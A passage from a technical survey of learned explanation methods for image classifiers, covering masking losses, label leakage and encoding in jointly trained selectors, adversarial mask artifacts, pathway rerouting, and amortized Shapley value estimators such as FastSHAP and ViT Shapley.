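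The largest gain came from continuing to train the classifier on masked pictures while the explainer learned, and using a pool of its past versions. This lowered the localization error from 35.7% to 33.4%, since a mask that fools one version may not fool the others. But the resulting map no longer describes one particular classifier, and Phang and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate for interpreting one. On ImageNet's official validation pictures, their best explainer for a pool had an error of 35.8%, and their best for a frozen classifier had 39.7%. Dabkowski and Gal had reported 36.9% for a frozen classifier, but their explainer had the advantage of being given the true class. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) goes further and trains the masking network and the classifier together on five equally weighted loss terms, including mask sparsity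 and smoothness, so training also shapes the classifier to suit its own explanations.

Phang and colleagues also found that the explainer needs very little data. With ten training images per class, the version trained for a pool of classifiers reached an error of 38.5%, only 2.7 points above the fully trained one. They concluded that learning to produce such masks is simpler than expected when the explainer can use the classifier's internal activations, and that researchers should reconsider the methods and metrics.

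### Training on the visible part alone

*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) leaves out the hidden-part term. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the masked picture plus penalties for area and spatial variation. The target is the class the classifier predicted, not the dataset's label, so the map for a misclassified picture explains the mistake. Only the top class is used because training on the full set of output probabilities was unstable. The explainer takes its features from a separate small network, ResNet-18, so that one design fits any classifier. Like Stalder and colleagues' explainer, it still needs gradients through the classifier during training.

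The premise is that features divide into signal and noise, so hiding the irrelevant ones should raise the classifier's confidence. In the paper's own results, applying P-TAME's full map as a mask raised confidence for 49% of the test pictures with VGG-16, 50% with ResNet-50 and 47% with ViT-B/16. For the rest, either the mask dimmed something that had supported the prediction, or the masked picture was unusual enough to lower confidence by itself.

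P-TAME did best on ViT-B/16. When Ntrougkas and colleagues kept only the top half of the pixels, average confidence fell by 19.6%, compared with 23.6% for T-TAME, an earlier version that reads the classifier's own features, and 40.7% for Grad-CAM. P-TAME was worse at ranking pixels. When they removed the most important pixels first, the prediction stayed the same 33.9% of the time for P-TAME, 27.7% for Grad-CAM and 24.7% for T-TAME (lower is better).

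Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute the gap to P-TAME's finer resolution, since ordering 3,136 cells is harder than ordering 49 or 196. Their tests with other feature networks give this only weak support. For ResNet-50, two alternatives with 49 cells scored 24.3% and 26.8%, compared with P-TAME's 26.1%, and both did worse than P-TAME when the least important pixels were removed first. The missing hidden-part term can't explain the gap to T-TAME either, because T-TAME is trained in the same way. The remaining difference is that T-TAME has access to the classifier's own features.

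Opti-CAM, a per-image method in the same comparison, shows that a map can have a good visible-part score and still rank pixels poorly. It adjusts each map to maximize the classifier's confidence in the masked image. On ViT-B/16, masking with the full map lowered average confidence by only 0.15%, the best result of any method. Keeping only the top 15% of pixels lowered it by 93.4%, the worst result, and removing the pixels ranked most important changed the prediction less often than with any other method.

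## Can an explainer meet its loss without showing what the classifier used?

A masking loss is low whenever the masked picture produces the right class, even if the map doesn't show what the classifier used. This can happen in three ways. A model may have learned to infer the class from the position of the visible pixels. The edges or fine texture of a mask can trigger the right class in a classifier that was never trained on masked pictures. The masked picture can also restore the classifier's output by activating different internal features than the original did.

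### A code in the position of the pixels

L2X and similar methods train the explainer and a masked-input model together. This literature calls them the selector and the predictor. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that such a pair can reach the best possible objective with masks that explain nothing. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\right],$$

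where $x$ is the picture, $y$ its class, $s$ the selector's mask, $m(x,s)$ the masked picture and $q$ the predictor's probability. The penalty $R$ grows with the number of visible pixels. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The selector receives the whole picture, so it can learn to classify it.
2. Hidden pixels carry a special marker value, so the predictor can tell which positions are visible.
3. A picture with $D$ pixels allows $\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}$ different masks with at most $n$ visible pixels. If this number is at least $K$, the number of classes, the selector can give each class a mask of its own.
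4. Because the networks train together, the predictor can learn which mask stands for which class.
5. If $K \leq D$, one visible pixel is enough, and the penalty favours this code over any mask that shows more.

Handwritten digits fall into ten classes, and each image here has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose the selector recognizes the digit and then shows one pixel in the top row: the first for a 0, the second for a 1, up to the tenth for a 9. These pixels are background, so their values carry no information about the digit, but the predictor can infer the digit from the pixel's position. If the penalty is 0.01 per visible pixel and the predictor makes no mistakes, the objective is −0.01. A mask that shows 50 pixels of the stroke reaches −0.50 at best. The selector can raise the objective slightly more by using an empty mask for one of the digits.

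There are 785 masks with at most one visible pixel, or 78 for each digit, so the selector could also signal 78 levels of confidence. Jethani and colleagues use this idea to extend their proof to pictures whose class is uncertain. The argument also holds if $y$ is the output of a frozen classifier instead of the dataset's label, in which case the map would reveal which class the classifier chose but not why.

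### Random masks as a remedy

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, an evaluator that learns to predict the class from randomly masked pictures. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x,r))\right],$$

where the random mask $r$ shows each pixel with probability 0.5. Since $r$ doesn't depend on the picture, its shape carries no information about the class, and the ideal evaluator outputs the true class probabilities given the visible values. If a selector's masks give high accuracy with its own predictor and much lower accuracy with EVAL-X, the two networks probably share a code. ROAR, an older test, trains a new model on the pictures that the explainer has masked, so this model can learn the code just as the predictor did. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes another repair from the literature,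 which fills hidden pixels with weighted sums of the visible ones next to them and so makes the mask's shape harder to read.

REAL-X builds the same protection into training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector learns to show as few pixels as possible while keeping that predictor accurate. Jethani and colleagues compared it with L2X, with INVASE (another jointly trained method) and with BASE-X, a control that uses REAL-X's optimizer but trains both networks jointly. The table shows percentage accuracy on handwritten digits. A model given the whole image reached 97.8%.

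| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X showed a single pixel per picture. When EVAL-X evaluated these selections, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, so L2X's own predictor got almost all its information about the digit from the pixel's position. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s with a few pixels or none.

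INVASE is a less clear case. Jethani and colleagues observed that it selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that is the same for every image cannot encode information about the image. Part of INVASE's drop may come from the evaluator, EVAL-X. It was trained on random masks that show about 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so its training included practically no masks as sparse as the ones it was used to evaluate. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate models for every subset of features and found only small differences, but they used tabular data with 11 variables, where all 2,048 subsets come up often in training.

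They also trained the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. This time the selectors chose blocks of pixels. All methods reached at least 73.0% accuracy with their own predictors, compared with 78.0% for a model that saw the full X-ray. With EVAL-X, accuracy fell to 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X, barely better than chance, while REAL-X did better. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

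The radiologists' ranking measures usefulness to a doctor, not faithfulness. The networks in these experiments also predicted the dataset's labels, so there was no separate frozen classifier to be faithful to. For each method, Jethani and colleagues picked the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full model, a rule that favours codes. The experiments show that joint training finds such codes in practice, but not how often it would with a larger pixel budget.

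### Maps that receive the true class

Leakage can also occur without joint training. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied class-dependent methods, such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, which produce a different map for each class. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of a cat next to a dog, half labelled "cat" and half "dog". Even a perfect model can only give each label a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that the map for the true label shows only the cat when the label is "cat" and only the dog when it is "dog". If a masked-input model gives the visible animal a probability of 0.95, its average log probability for the true label is −0.051, compared with −0.693 for the whole picture. The map predicts the label better than the picture does, which is possible only because the method received the label.

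The 2023 paper proves that this can happen and reports that it did with popular methods on clinical data. It also proves that a method without access to the true label cannot beat the full input on average. Asking for a map of the predicted class therefore solves the labelling problem, but the map can still overstate the classifier's confidence. For example, a classifier that gives "cat" 0.52 on an image of a cat and a dog may give it 0.95 once the dog is hidden.

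The proposed remedy is a distribution-aware method, which prefers masks that keep all the class probabilities close to their original values. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In the example, it is zero if both animals stay visible and 0.83 if only the cat does. REAL-X is distribution-aware, whereas Dabkowski and Gal's explainer takes a class as input and is class-dependent.

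The cat-only map is correct if the question is what supports "cat", and a user may want only that. It misleads a user who takes it to show everything that influenced the prediction, and it scores higher than it should in a benchmark that supplies the true label.

### Where the definitions differ

Later papers tried to define leakage independently of any training method. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) distinguishes two forms. Given the visible values, a selector has label leakage if knowing which mask it chose changes the probability of the class, and feature leakage if that knowledge changes the probability of the hidden values. The paper's example, adapted to images, has two regions that are each lit or dark with equal probability, and the class is the number of lit regions.

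| Region 1 | Region 2 | What the selector shows | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | Lit | Region 1, lit | 2 |
| Dark | Lit | Region 2, lit | 1 |
| Lit | Dark | Region 2, dark | 1 |
| Dark | Dark | Nothing | 0 |

Each view comes from only one picture. A predictor can therefore always identify the class and reconstruct the hidden regions, even though the selector hides five of the eight values. Without the code, a lit region 1 would leave classes 1 and 2 equally likely.

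Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both forms if and only if the probability of choosing a mask depends only on the values that the mask shows. An explainer that uses the whole photograph to select the dog's head generally violates this strict condition, and so does REAL-X. Their method, SUWR, meets it by revealing the picture in steps. The first choice is the same for every picture, each later choice depends only on what is already visible, and revealed parts can't be hidden again. To find a small bird in a large sky, SUWR may therefore have to reveal a lot of sky, all of which stays in the map.

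*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a less demanding definition. Let $x_v$ be the values in the visible region $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the method chose exactly that region and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability, the class still depends on $E_v$ once $x_v$ is known. This is nearly the same as label leakage as Oosterhuis and colleagues define it, but Puli and colleagues have no counterpart to feature leakage.

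Three cases show where the definitions disagree. The first column of results covers the one-pixel digit code, and the second covers the cat-or-dog map that receives the true label. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which an object in the centre determines the class. The selector always shows that object, but it also shows the top left corner whenever the hidden bottom right corner is dark.

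| Definition | Digit code | Map given the true label | Corner mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jethani and colleagues (2023): predicts the label better than the full picture | No leakage | Leakage | No leakage |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues: label or feature leakage | Leakage | Leakage | Leakage |
| Puli and colleagues: encoding | Encoding | Not covered | No encoding |

The digit code falls outside the 2023 definition because the selector infers the class from the picture, so it can't use information that the picture lacks. The true-label map falls outside the definition of Puli and colleagues because they consider only explanations computed from the picture. Their definition seems the most useful of the three for someone reading a map. The corner mask shows the reader an irrelevant corner, which does no harm, whereas the digit code hides everything that mattered.

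### Hidden switches

Puli and colleagues also describe a subtler kind of encoding. A picture contains a coloured panel and two animals, one above the other, and the panel's colour determines which animal gives the picture its label. A selector that shows only the relevant animal reveals the colour through its choice, without showing the panel. Jethani and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that joint training favours this omission, because the predictor can infer the colour from which region is visible, and showing the panel would add to the penalty.

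Random-mask training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the test case of Puli and colleagues, each animal is a cat or a dog with equal probability, each panel colour is equally likely, and the label matches the relevant animal 90% of the time. An evaluator that sees only a cat at the top gives "cat" a probability of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Its average log probability for the true label is then:

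| What the mask shows | Average log probability | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant animal | −0.441 | Yes |
| Always the top animal | −0.611 | No |
| Always the panel | −0.693 | No |
| The relevant animal and the panel | −0.325 | No |

If the mask may show only one region, EVAL-X ranks the encoding mask first. REAL-X's training objective also ranks it first when the penalty per region exceeds 0.116, the gain from adding the panel. Puli and colleagues therefore call EVAL-X a weak detector, meaning that only a non-encoding explanation can get its best possible score, but an encoding one can rank first when the mask has to be small. They prove that ROAR isn't even a weak detector, since it gives the encoding mask its best possible score. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, uses the mutual information between the class and the choice of mask, given the visible values. This information is about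 0.10 for the encoding mask and zero for every non-encoding one.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, proved a more general result about switches. The 2021 proofs required either no more classes than features, or a different set of relevant features for each state of the switch. The new result requires neither, as long as the class depends on a feature only through the category its value falls into, such as red or blue. If training always replaces hidden features with the same value, the selector can hide the panel whenever it is red, and the predictor can learn that a hidden panel means red. This lowers the penalty without making the prediction worse. The panel can then go unmarked at least as often as its most common colour occurs, or half the time if both colours are equally common.

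No image experiment has tested this bound. In tabular datasets with 11 variables, where the switch had two equally likely states, INVASE marked the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek had median rates of 100%. Hide&Seek trains its selector and predictor jointly, but it replaces each hidden feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the dataset, so the predictor can't easily tell which features are hidden.

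This remedy may transfer poorly to photographs. Independent draws for each pixel would fill the hidden part with static, which a predictor could easily distinguish from a smooth visible part. Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is impossible if the replacements follow the true distribution given the visible features, but their proof assumes that the set of visible features is fixed. The selector chooses that set after seeing the input. For example, suppose three regions are black or white at random, and the class is the colour of region 3. If the selector shows region 1 or region 2, whichever matches region 3, the predictor can guess the class from the majority colour with 62.5% accuracy instead of 50%, even with ideal replacements. The proof doesn't rule out this code, although training wouldn't produce it because showing region 3 would work better.

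The image test in *Hide&Seek* used 1,397 test pictures of handwritten threes and eights. The underlying models for all five methods were at least 99.1% accurate. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left arcs that distinguish an eight from a three, although nobody knows which pixels the networks needed.

### Patterns that trigger a frozen classifier

Freezing the classifier prevents the two networks from developing a shared code during training. For example, the classifier cannot learn that a single visible pixel in the top row means "seven". But it still produces an output for every possible array of pixels, including arrays that no camera would produce. Training follows the classifier's gradients towards any mask that lowers the loss, and some masks lower it by acting as adversarial attacks, which are small, targeted changes that alter the output without removing the evidence.

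*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) gives an example from a search for masks one image at a time. A mask that should have deleted a pole added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky and left the pole in place. Replacing pixels with noise or a constant colour caused such artifacts more easily than blurring, because it creates sharper contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learned a coarse mask and enlarged and smoothed it, so that it could no longer adapt to the classifier's quirks in fine detail.

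*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) points out that artifacts are not necessarily a mistake, because they might be relevant to the classifier's decision. It measured completeness (roughly, how well masks can support the classifier's own answer) and soundness (how poorly they can support wrong answers). Coarse masks and a total-variation penalty lowered completeness but greatly improved soundness. An unrestricted mask therefore supports the right class better, but partly because it can support almost any class. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) takes the stricter view that adversarial effects are hardly relevant to saliency, since they need not involve the features behind the original classification.

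Region-level masks restrict the explainer more than a smoothness penalty does. A mask for a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 values if each pixel is set separately, but only 196 if it switches whole 16 × 16 patches on or off, as in the patch-ranking explainer of Schinagl and colleagues. Such a mask can't draw fine patterns, but it still creates straight edges and blank squares. It also can't locate anything smaller than a patch. It doesn't prevent codes in joint training either, as the chest X-rays showed, because a single block is more than enough to encode the class when there are only two.

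Training a model on many partly hidden images makes blank squares ordinary inputs, so the explainer gains less from the square itself. If the model trains only on random masks, as in REAL-X, it also doesn't learn a code from the explainer's masks. However, the map then explains this model instead of the original classifier. When an eye is hidden, the masked-input model may rely on the ears, even if the original classifier never did. Its training also covers only the kinds of masks the developer sampled, so an explainer may still produce other kinds that exploit the model.

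### The same output by a different route

Even a mask with no obvious artifact can mislead if the classifier reaches the right class on the masked picture through features that played little part in its original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) calls this pathway rerouting. To see what the insertion score rewards, Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which optimizes that score directly. It searches for five nested masks that replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture, raises the class score on each, penalizes any mask of the wrong size, and averages the five into one map. EQO shows what kinds of maps can score well, but a trained explainer may not find the same solutions because EQO runs a separate search for each picture.

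They then tested whether the score depended on the channels (the learned feature detectors in a layer) that had supported the original prediction. For each unmasked picture, they switched off channels in the last feature block one by one, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

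$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}.$$

A high $\rho$ means the map's score hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction. The table shows results for 3,000 ImageNet images per classifier.

| Method | VGG-16: insertion / deletion / $\rho$ | ResNet-50: insertion / deletion / $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.102 / 0.388 | 0.563 / 0.139 / 0.433 |
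| RISE | 0.431 / 0.103 / 0.357 | 0.480 / 0.125 / 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.729 / 0.185 / 0.793 | 0.849 / 0.207 / 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict | 0.512 / 0.117 / 0.360 | 0.590 / 0.121 / 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, relaxed | 0.566 / 0.081 / 0.423 | 0.626 / 0.093 / 0.458 |

EQO had by far the best insertion scores and kept about four fifths of them when the supporting channels were switched off. Switching off the same channels on the original pictures had at least halved the class probability. This suggests that EQO's masked pictures activate other channels more strongly than the originals do. Switching off equally many random channels left the scores of all methods almost unchanged, with $\rho$ near 0.995. EQO's poor deletion scores were another warning sign, since removing the regions it ranked highest did not quickly destroy the prediction.

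Zhang and McMillan also applied EQO to completely black images, where any pattern has to come from the mask. EQO still produced the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of targets on convolutional classifiers, and for 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. Artifacts and rerouting therefore overlap, because a mask that introduces its own evidence can also bypass the features that the real evidence activated.

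The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, compares each internal activation with its value for the original picture and, during the search, discards any part of the gradient that would push the activation further from that value. The relaxed version only stops inactive units from becoming active. Both bring $\rho$ back to the range of the other methods and reduce the success rate on black pictures to 0.4% or less, while keeping higher insertion scores than Grad-CAM. One test isn't enough, because a third variant had an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG-16 but still produced the requested class from 95.2% of black pictures.

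Other measurements separate the methods less clearly. At the last feature block of VGG-16, the squared difference between the activations for masked and original pictures was 3.619 for EQO and 0.731 for RISE. But by cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activations, integrated gradients was further from the original than EQO (0.260 against 0.344). On DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan hid supporting patches instead of switching off channels. EQO's ratio there was 0.453, slightly lower than the 0.467 and 0.462 of two established methods, so the evidence for rerouting on that model comes from the black pictures and the changed activations.

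The ratio also depends on their choice to intervene on channels at one block, and setting a channel to zero can itself create an unnatural internal state. They report that EQO still stood out at other layers of VGG-16 and with other stopping thresholds, but they give no value of $\rho$ above which a map becomes unfaithful. Redundancy makes such a value hard to set. If a classifier can recognize an animal from either eye, a map that shows only the right eye may keep its score after the channels for the left eye are set to zero, even though the classifier used both.

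## What does an explainer learn from noisy or biased labels?

Some explainers estimate Shapley values, which have an exact definition. With a lot of computation, researchers can calculate these values almost exactly for a few images and measure how far an explainer's maps are from them. This shows which errors in the training labels the explainer averages away and which it reproduces. Explainers trained with masking losses can't be tested this way, because those losses don't define a correct map.

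### The Shapley value

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's profit among its members. For an image, the members are the regions, and the profit $v(S)$ is the class probability when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. With $d$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

This is the average change in the class probability when region $i$ appears, if the regions appear one at a time in random order.

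The four-region classifier needs at least one eye and one ear, so in whatever order the regions are revealed, exactly one raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. Each region does so in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so its Shapley value is $0.8 \times 6/24 = 0.20$. Occlusion gave every region zero because it hides each region only while all the others are visible.

The four values add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty picture. This holds for every classifier and is called efficiency. Regions that contribute equally get equal values, and a region that never changes the output gets zero. But the values don't show how regions work together. A classifier that added 0.2 for each visible region would get the same map, although its output wouldn't depend on any particular combination of eyes and ears.

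### Training without precomputed values

KernelSHAP, a widely used per-image method, uses the fact that the Shapley values are also the best additive approximation to the classifier. It draws random masks, runs the classifier on each, and finds the scores for which $v(\emptyset)$ plus the scores of the visible regions is as close as possible to $v(S)$. The scores must add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\emptyset)$. The probability of drawing a mask with $k$ visible regions is proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$. With 196 patches, about 17% of the masks show only one patch or hide only one.

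Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, turned this fitting problem into a training loss. Their explainer outputs scores $\phi_i(x,y;\theta)$ for picture $x$ and class $y$, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\left(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

At each step, the program samples a picture and some masks, compares sums of the explainer's scores with the outputs for the masked pictures, and updates the explainer's weights, all without computing a Shapley value. Jethani and colleagues proved that the explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values if the network is flexible enough and its scores satisfy efficiency. The program can enforce efficiency by spreading any missing amount equally over the regions.

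The lowest possible loss is usually above zero. In the toy example, scores of 0.20 imply that any two regions raise the output by 0.4. The actual increase is 0.8 for an eye and an ear, and zero for two eyes. The exact Shapley values therefore have a loss of 0.073. This loss reflects how far the classifier is from additive, not an error in the map.

To obtain $v(S)$ for every mask, FastSHAP uses a masked-input model $g$, which learns to predict the original classifier's output for the full picture from the visible part $x_S$. Its training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, $D_{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S))$, over random masks. The ideal result is

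$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right],$$

the classifier's average output over all pictures that share the visible part. As in REAL-X, training this model on random masks prevents a shared code with the explainer.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on a ResNet-50 classifier using CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes, and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They divided each image into 14 × 14 regions. For the evaluation, they trained a separate masked-input model and recorded how often its top class matched the original prediction. The exclusion and inclusion scores correspond to deletion and insertion but use this agreement instead of the class probability.

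| Method | CIFAR-10: exclusion / inclusion | ImageNette: exclusion / inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, same masked-input model | 0.54 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden regions set to zero | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.73 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion scores, with Grad-CAM close behind on ImageNette, while KernelSHAP with the masked-input model had the best inclusion scores. FastSHAP and this version of KernelSHAP estimate the same values from the same model, so they would score alike if both were accurate. At least one of them was therefore far off, but we can't tell which because Jethani and colleagues didn't compute the true values for images, which they considered infeasible. They also didn't enforce efficiency in the image experiments.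 This shifts every region's ideal score by the same amount (in the toy example, from 0.20 to 0.246), so it doesn't affect the ranking or these results.

The difference in speed was much clearer. KernelSHAP with the masked-input model took 586 minutes to explain 1,000 ImageNette images, while FastSHAP took about 2.4 seconds. Training FastSHAP took another 146 minutes, about as long as KernelSHAP took to explain 250 images.

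### Vision transformers

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) adapted the method to this type of classifier. Blocking all attention to a patch keeps it from affecting a transformer's prediction, so the patch doesn't need replacement values. But when more than about a quarter of the patches were hidden this way, the predictions of unadapted classifiers drifted away from those for the full image. Fine-tuning on random masks largely prevented this. It worked equally well when the hidden patches were set to zero instead, so the fine-tuning mattered more than how the patches were hidden.

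Their explainer, ViT Shapley, is itself a vision transformer. It starts from the fine-tuned classifier's weights and outputs a score for every patch and every class in one pass. Covert and colleagues also proved that its loss limits its error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi\|_2 \leq \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\right)},$$

where $\phi_\theta$ is the explainer's map, $\phi$ the exact one, $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss of the exact Shapley values and $H_{d-1} = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{d-1}$, which is about 5.85 for 196 patches. In the toy example, a map with 0.4 for each eye and 0 for each ear has a loss of 0.116. That is 0.044 above the minimum, and the formula gives 0.40, exactly the distance between this map and the correct one.

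In practice $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown. The best ImageNette explainer had a validation loss of 4.309, and the worst of five alternative designs had 4.332. Losses like these are enough to rank designs, but not to tell how far any of them is from the exact values.

The next table shows results for ImageNette and for MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Besides measuring insertion and deletion, Covert and colleagues hid random sets of patches and correlated the fall in class probability with the sum of the hidden patches' scores (a higher correlation is better).

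| Method | ImageNette: insertion / deletion / correlation | MURA: insertion / deletion / correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 / 0.691 / 0.711 | 0.971 / 0.307 / 0.707 |
| RISE | 0.977 / 0.860 / 0.704 | 0.957 / 0.573 / 0.618 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.967 / 0.779 / 0.705 | 0.900 / 0.551 / 0.646 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 / 0.937 / 0.680 | 0.899 / 0.681 / 0.631 |
| Random order | 0.951 / 0.951 / – | 0.849 / 0.847 / – |

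ViT Shapley's clearest advantage was on deletion. Insertion scores on ImageNette leave little room for improvement, since even a random order scores 0.951. On a third dataset, of 37 cat and dog breeds, RISE matched ViT Shapley on insertion (0.946 against 0.945), but its deletion score was worse (0.505 against 0.388).

On ImageNette, the methods' correlations for the correct class differ little. Hiding more patches usually lowers that class's probability further, so even a map with the same positive score everywhere would correlate with the drop. The other nine classes are a harder test because hiding the main object often raises their probabilities. For those classes, ViT Shapley's correlation was 0.672, while RISE, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation all scored below −0.67. ViT Shapley also had the best insertion score, 0.093 compared with 0.023 for RISE.

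These tests favour ViT Shapley because they score images with hidden patches using the same fine-tuned classifier that defines its training target. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated a removal test with a separately trained evaluator, and ViT Shapley again came first. When they retrained a classifier on the masked images, as in ROAR, several other methods did better than ViT Shapley. They attributed this to information leaking through the positions of the removed patches. When they retrained the classifier without position information, removing the patches ViT Shapley ranked highest reduced accuracy fastest over the first few patches.

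A direct comparison with reference Shapley values gives better evidence that the explainer learned its target. ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 masks per image. Training it on two GPUs took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA.

### What the explainer learns from imperfect labels

A simpler approach is to estimate the Shapley values of each training picture once, with a cheap method, and train the explainer to reproduce the estimates. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert and colleagues worked out how good these labels have to be. As before, $t(x)$ is the target map, $s(x)$ the label and $a_\theta(x)$ the explainer's output. Four averages over the pictures matter:

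- The true error, $L = \mathbb{E}\|a_\theta(x) - t(x)\|^2$, which the developer wants to reduce.
- The training loss, $\tilde{L} = \mathbb{E}\|a_\theta(x) - s(x)\|^2$, which the developer can measure.
- The variance, $N = \mathbb{E}\|s(x) - \mathbb{E}[s(x) \mid x]\|^2$, the random scatter of the labels around their own mean.
- The bias, $B = \mathbb{E}\|\mathbb{E}[s(x) \mid x] - t(x)\|^2$, the squared distance between that mean and the target.

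They proved that

$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde{L} - N} - \sqrt{B}\right)^2 \leq L \leq \left(\sqrt{\tilde{L} - N} + \sqrt{B}\right)^2.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. For one picture, split the difference between output and label into two parts, from the output to the mean label and from the mean label to the actual label. The second part averages to zero, so the expected training loss is the squared distance from the output to the mean label plus the variance.
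2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the output to the target is at most the distance from the output to the mean label plus the distance from there to the target. It is at least the difference between the two.
3. Square both limits and average them over all pictures. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the product term and gives the result.

The lowest possible training loss is $N$, which the explainer reaches when it outputs each picture's mean label. Both sides of the bound then equal $B$. More pictures or a larger network can bring the explainer's outputs closer to these means, but they can't move the means closer to the target.

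Two hypothetical teachers for the four-region classifier show the difference. The first always assigns 0.4 to each eye and 0 to each ear. The second reveals the regions in a single random order and assigns 0.8 to the region that raises the output.

| Teacher | Average squared error of a label | Bias $B$ | Variance $N$ | Lowest training loss | Explainer's error at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
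| 0.4 per eye, 0 per ear | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| One random order | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

The second teacher's labels are on average three times as far off as the first's, and the explainer trained on them has the higher training loss. But the second teacher's errors cancel out, so its explainer converges to the correct value of 0.20 for each region, while the first teacher's explainer keeps an error of 0.16 however long it trains. Like the first teacher, Grad-CAM produces the same map every time.

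If the explainer fits the teacher's labels imperfectly, the remaining error can add to the teacher's bias or cancel part of it. With the first teacher and a training loss of 0.01, the true error can be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.25. An explainer that copies a biased teacher slightly imperfectly can therefore be closer to the truth than one that copies it exactly.

In practice, each training picture has only one label, so the explainer has to average out the noise across similar pictures. A network that memorized every label would reproduce the noise. Covert and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the version with the lowest loss on separate pictures with independently estimated labels. For a linear explainer, they also proved an upper limit on the excess loss. This limit grows with the variance of the labels and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps. Doubling the variance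 at most doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same limit. They expect variance to slow the training of neural networks too, but they didn't prove it.

### Tests with three teachers

Covert and colleagues tested the theory on ImageNette with a ViT-B classifier and 196 patches per picture. In the noisiest setting, each label came from KernelSHAP with only 512 masks. KernelSHAP has a small bias that disappears as the number of masks grows, so under the theory an explainer should be able to learn from its labels. To measure the error, they ran KernelSHAP on 100 pictures with a million masks each.

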